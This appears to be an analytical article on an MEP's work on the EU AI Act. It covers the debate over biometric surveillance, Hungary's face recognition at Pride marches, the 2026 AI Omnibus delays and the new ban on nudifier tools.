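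"Up to 99%" fairly described what a badly set system could do, but by 2023 it did not reflect how a good one performed. Breyer also said the technology discriminates against under-represented groups. Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were Black, which is consistent with his complaint, although ten cases are too few to measure a bias.

The Pirates also object to mass scanning itself, which Breyer said has "a chilling effect on a free and diverse society". The London police scanned three million people to get about two thousand alerts. The objection applies at least as much to software that works, because a government that wants to know who attended a demonstration has more use for accurate software than for the kind that failed in Cardiff.

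### The case for exceptions

In spring 2021 about 40 MEPs signed Patrick Breyer's letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. According to his *Commission President Von der Leyen rejects critism of MEPs*, she defended face surveillance as a way to look for missing children and criminal suspects, and described the exceptions as few and narrowly defined. Breyer replied that she had not given one example of the technology being effective, and that the police are always looking for thousands of serious suspects.

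Von der Leyen's case is strongest for the missing child, the example she put first. In an abduction a few hours can matter, and a search of recordings may come too late. The false-alarm problem also nearly disappears when the police are looking for one face. At one false match per million comparisons, a search for one child among 100,000 passers-by would produce 0.1 false alarms on average, while a search for Breyer's 6,000 suspects in the same crowd would produce about 600. Breyer's objection therefore applies mainly to long watchlists. Parliament's ban would have prohibited both searches, even with a judge's consent.

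The case for using live biometric surveillance against terrorism is harder to assess. Breyer said there was "not a single example" of it preventing an attack, but police may not publicise attacks they prevent, and the exception also covers suspects they want to arrest after an attack. Still, anyone who proposes to scan whole crowds should be able to show some benefit, rather than appeal to terrorism in general terms.

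Amnesty International rejected any exceptions. In *EU*, its response to the December deal, Mher Hakobyan cited the organisation's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories as evidence that no safeguards can prevent the harm. Police in those places did not work under Article 5, so the research is better evidence about weak rules than about strict ones. Hakobyan also criticised the lawmakers for letting European companies export AI systems that the Act bans at home.

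### Was a flawed law better than none?

Most MEPs thought the Act was worth passing, and the Pirates also saw some benefits in it. Kolaja welcomed the ban on social scoring and the rules he had secured on e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams and can mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating, but he concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives". Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi criticised the Act but credited it with basic safeguards. AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations urged Germany to use its freedom to pass a complete national ban.

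Rejecting the Act would not have banned any biometric surveillance. Police would have remained under the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which allow biometric processing where it is "strictly necessary" and let national authorities make much of that judgement. Parliament would have had to start again after the June 2024 election, with one Pirate instead of four. The Pirates argued that a law with detailed conditions for face surveillance makes it look normal, and that governments would treat the conditions as instructions. Their four votes could not change the result, so they could register that objection without risking the parts of the law they liked.

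### Hungary

A year after Breyer's warning, on 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament changed three laws within 24 hours. The police now had to ban assemblies that "promote" or display homosexuality or gender reassignment, which meant Pride marches. Attending a banned march was a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The police could also now use face recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking. Previously, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, they could use it only for petty offences punishable by detention. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) added that the authorities could collect the fines as taxes, without giving people an effective remedy.

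Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025), in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, used the legislation to work out how Hungary's facial recognition system operates. The police film a demonstration and send a still image of a face to the database of the national forensic institute, which holds templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The software returns the five closest matches, and the police decide whether any of them is the person in the picture.

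None of the exceptions in Article 5 covers this, because attending a banned march is not a serious crime and carries no four-year sentence. But the ban applies only if the identification is "real-time" and serves law enforcement. Simon and colleagues argued that it met both conditions. They considered it real-time because the police could connect to the database directly during a march and identify someone who was still there. They considered it law enforcement because EU case law looks at the nature of an offence and its penalty, so Hungary could not avoid the ban by calling the offence petty. The "real-time" argument depended on how the police would work in practice, which Simon and colleagues had asked them to disclose. If officers went through the footage the next day and posted the fines, the looser rules on recordings would apply, and those were not due to take effect until August 2026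 (the AI Omnibus has since delayed them).

Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Zsiros in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* that Hungary's plan was illegal, and called it the Act's first big test. A Commission spokesperson told Zsiros that the plan's legality depended on whether the police used the software live or afterwards. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that the Commission was still examining the plan in May 2025. It is unclear whether Gregorová spoke publicly about the Hungarian law.

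Budapest Pride went ahead that June as a city event, with a record crowd. The march in Pécs that October was an ordinary assembly, so the new law applied to it in full.

The police banned the Pécs march and the supreme court upheld the ban, but people marched anyway, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025). Three rights groups accused the Commission of silence and asked it to open an infringement procedure, the first step towards taking Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* (2026), published by ECNL, a European civil-society law centre, reports that observers saw face recognition vans at both marches. It describes the police's use of the technology as still "unchallenged" a year later.

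Hungarian voters and a different EU law then did more for Pride than the AI Act had. Viktor Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) recounts that nine days later the Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 "child protection" law on which the Pride ban rested, and that in June prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers of both marches. The ruling did not concern face recognition. The police let Budapest Pride go ahead that June, although a civil liberties lawyer pointed out in Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) that the ban had not been repealed.

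On 13 October 2026 the Hungarian parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). That takes away the main legal ground for banning a Pride march. A separate act, which was still in force in June, allows the use of face recognition for any petty offence, regardless of what a demonstration is about.

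## Amending and enforcing the AI Act since 2024

The AI Act's rules on searching recordings, which might have restrained the Hungarian police, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They are among the duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Act allows on conditions such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill, known as the AI Omnibus, to postpone those duties and change other parts of the Act. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply. It also bans nudifiers, AI tools that make sexual or nude images of a real person without consent.

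### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The Act sets its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate, and companies look to technical standards to find out how to test for accuracy. Both the standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and certify the systems were behind schedule. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also wanted to "get rid of regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

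Industry dominated at least some of the consultations behind the bill. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, described one with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) also reports that organisers of a "reality check" meeting polled attendees on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

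The standards were late, but the bill went further than the delay justified. The original Act lets a company in a high-risk field decide that its own system is not high-risk, provided it registers the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish that registration. The negotiators kept it, but companies no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and eight other organisations object in their joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this will make such systems hard to track.

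### Four votes in three months

Gregorová became her group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee on 26 January 2026, five days after Parliament appointed the two rapporteurs. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to apply six months after it decided that companies had the support they needed. The rapporteurs preferred fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, and Parliament and the Council both adopted them.

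| 2026 | What MEPs voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Draft position, in the two committees | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Parliament's position, in plenary | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | Deal with the Council, in the two committees | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Deal with the Council, in plenary | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Gregorová, a substitute on her committee, does not appear in the European Parliament's roll call for 18 March. Eight Greens/EFA members, including Kim van Sparrentak, voted for the draft and one voted against.

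Abstentions rose sharply in June, and much of the discontent came from the right. The European Conservatives and Reformists had backed the text in March but announced that they would abstain because it did too little for AI developers. A motion by the right-wing Patriots for Europe to reject the deal failed by 135 votes to 468. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Greens/EFA and the Left also complained, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though both welcomed the nudifier ban.

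In her statement on the day of the final vote, Gregorová praised the ban and did not mention the rest of the law, so the statement does not show how she voted.

### The delay and the wrongly identified man

The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the ban on live identification by the police.

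Suppose that in spring 2027 the police search a railway station's recordings for a known suspect, and the software picks out the wrong man. The AI Act would not yet give him the protections postponed until December 2027. The postponed rules require the police to get approval for such a search from a court or an administrative authority, and the maker to test and document the software's accuracy. They also require two trained people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, unless national law exempts the police from that check. The man could still rely on data protection law and the national courts, and on Article 5 if the police identified him live.

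He may have to wait longer than that, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, every later unit of the same model is also exempt. The exemption covers users as well as makers, so it appears to postpone the approval requirement too. It ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so police could use an older system for more than three years after his arrest without meeting the high-risk rules.

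Private users have no such end date. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely. The exemption was already in the 2024 Act, but the Omnibus postponed its cut-off date by 16 months. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, warned that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, because those would otherwise face the most duties.

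### Sensitive data and a stronger AI Office

Testing whether face recognition wrongly flags Black people more often than others requires knowing who in the test data is Black. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, health, religion and biometric identifiers as special categories of data and generally forbids using them. The 2024 Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems and need such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models.

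The data must be strictly necessary for correcting bias, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate. The organisation must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that the rapporteurs, in a compromise dated 11 March, proposed dropping the word "strict" for systems that are not high-risk. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics high risk applications* reports that the stricter test was back by the plenary vote two weeks later. It remained in the final law.

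EDRi still considers the exception dangerous. It argues that advanced AI tools can often re-identify people in data with the names removed. It also points out that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's other duties, so regulators will find it harder to check what happens to the data. The second objection is more serious because the conditions look strict but depend on enforcement.

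Enforcement has partly moved to Brussels. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and impose fines. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Ordinary face-recognition software belongs to neither group, so national authorities, including Hungary's, still supervise it.

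### How the nudifier ban works

The Omnibus adds two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A company that offers such a system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

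- It intends the system to produce the forbidden material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

If a general image generator lets people upload a photo and describe the changes they want, its maker can foresee that some users will try to undress people with it, even though the maker does not intend that use. The maker could remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, and filter both the requests and the images it produces. If users find a wording that gets past the filters and someone reports it, the maker has to respond. If a user downloads an open model and substantially retrains it to produce nudes, the ban does not make the original developer responsible.

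A nudifier website has a harder task, because producing nudes is its purpose. It can operate legally only if the people in the pictures agree, so it needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Soares reports that researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, who analysed the earlier drafts, warned that checking consent could create privacy risks and found it unclear how effective a company's safeguards would have to be. The final law's recitals refer to the state of the art and to measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, which still leaves much for the regulator to decide.

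An organisation or professional breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a user excludes people acting privately, so a schoolboy who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is a matter for criminal law. The ban also does not cover cartoons, or realistic pictures in which the intimate parts are covered.

Gregorová described the ban in broader terms than the law supports. She wrote in *Gregorová (Piráti): Nejlepší možný štít evropské ekonomiky*, a ParlamentníListy.cz column from the day of the final vote, that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was making several thousand nude images an hour and that this would no longer be possible from 2 December. She also wrote that providers would have to take all technical and organisational measures to prevent it, but the law requires only "reasonable and adequate" ones. In her group's press release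 that day, she spoke of AI images of women "being abused, restrained or degraded", but the ban covers such images only if they are sexually explicit or show intimate parts.

The ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The AI Office supervises Grok because it runs on its maker's own model and is built into the platform X. The Office must send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, so it is too early to judge compliance in the first days of the ban.

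### Who got the ban into the law?

Gregorová wrote in the same column that she had "managed to push through" the ban. In March, Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* had credited the ban to an initiative and an amendment by the group, without naming the amendment's author. Van Sparrentak said they had to "push hard against Conservatives".

The governments in the Council were working on the same idea. Stieffatre reported for the news agency Agence Europe that the MEPs' compromise of 11 March added a ban "following the example of the Council". The agency had covered the Council's plan two issues before it covered the shadow rapporteurs' first amendments. The Council settled its mandate 13 days before Parliament adopted its position. Greens/EFA may well have been the first to propose the ban inside Parliament, but both Parliament and the Council wanted one by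 the time the trilogue began.

In their accounts, the rapporteurs do not single out the group either. Michael McNamara said he was proud that "this Parliament fought for the ban", according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. Arba Kokalari, his conservative colleague, mentioned only the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The EU would probably have banned nudifiers in 2026 without Gregorová. The negotiators still had to settle the wording and the date. McNamara had hoped the ban could apply from July, and the Council was proposing roughly February 2027. As one of the negotiators, Gregorová could influence that compromise, but there is no public record of what she contributed.

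Gregorová is not known to have proposed any change to the rules on biometric identification. Her statements on the law in March and June concern nudifiers, and the Omnibus did not change the biometric rules in Article 5. European Parliament data list five meetings that she declared as shadow rapporteur on the bill. They were with two industry associations, the French AI company Mistral, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

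### Legal certainty or deregulation?

McNamara defended the Omnibus as a way to create legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Kokalari was more enthusiastic and told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The argument for a delay was strong by the final vote. If MEPs had rejected the deal, the high-risk duties would have applied less than seven weeks later. Companies would have had to guess how to meet them, and some national supervisors were not ready to check compliance.

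EDRi replied that the EU should have provided guidance and properly funded authorities instead. That was good advice for 2025, but following it could not have produced the missing standards by August 2026. EDRi's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies have a reason to lobby against every new rule a second time if they can get a law reopened before its main duties apply. Late standards could have justified a short bill that changed the dates, but the Omnibus also cut the public information about self-exempted systems and moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules to separate product safety law.

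Greens/EFA agreed with much of this in March, when it called the Commission's bill an attempt at deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape". By June the group was saying in a press release that it had turned that attempt into a win for women and children. Van Sparrentak said they had kept deregulation "to a minimum". She had some grounds for saying so, because in March she had feared that medical devices, toys and smartwatches would leave the AI Act's general rules too, and only machinery did.

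EDRi had urged MEPs to vote against the whole package and to stop "presenting limited damage control as victories". It also criticised the ban itself, because it feared that companies would remove lawful sexual content. It argued that new prohibitions belonged in the Act's annual review, with proper consultation of the people affected. The final text partly addresses the concern about lawful content, because it exempts consensual material and requires only reasonable safeguards. The review would have allowed more careful drafting, but it would have required a new Commission proposal and probably delayed the ban.

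Greens/EFA could not have stopped the law, which passed by 423 votes to 57. It could try to limit the damage by staying in the negotiations, and the narrower exemption for products suggests that those who resisted had some success. But the gain on nudifiers does not make up for the delay to the biometric rules, because the two protect people from different things. The complaints about deregulation came from the group and van Sparrentak. In her own statements on the Omnibus, Gregorová does not say what she thought of the delay.

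### Private messages, data protection and cybersecurity

In September 2024 Gregorová succeeded Patrick Breyer as shadow rapporteur on "chat control", the proposed law on scanding private messages. Since January 2026 she has held the same role on a separate bill to extend a temporary exception that let platforms scan messages voluntarily. Parliament rejected that extension, she wrote in July, but it returned for a second reading on a fast track. At that stage only an absolute majority, 361 MEPs, can reject or amend the text, so every absence in effect helps it pass. She told the chamber that the fast-track vote broke Parliament's rules. In *Evropští lidovci zneužívají svoji pozici*, she accused the conservative European People's Party of abusing its position as the largest group and wrote that "no means no".

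She is also a shadow rapporteur on the data omnibus, which accompanies the AI Omnibus and would amend the GDPR and other data laws. EDRi fears that the bill will let developers keep sensitive data in AI training sets when removing the data would take disproportionate effort. By June 2026 Gregorová had discussed the bill with the privacy campaigners noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor, and companies including Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and Shopify.

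The AI liability directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court, which might have helped someone a biometric system had wrongly identified. Gregorová became a shadow rapporteur for a committee opinion on the directive in September 2024, but the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

Gregorová is rapporteur for the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, and this time she has the file from the committee stage, early enough to write the first draft. The bill covers security certification and suppliers that could pose a risk to European networks. Between February and May 2026 she declared meetings on it with Apple, Siemens, the Czech cybersecurity agency, Russia's Kaspersky and China's Alibaba. In April she discussed both the bill and the dual-use regulation, the export law she negotiated in 2020, with Amazon.
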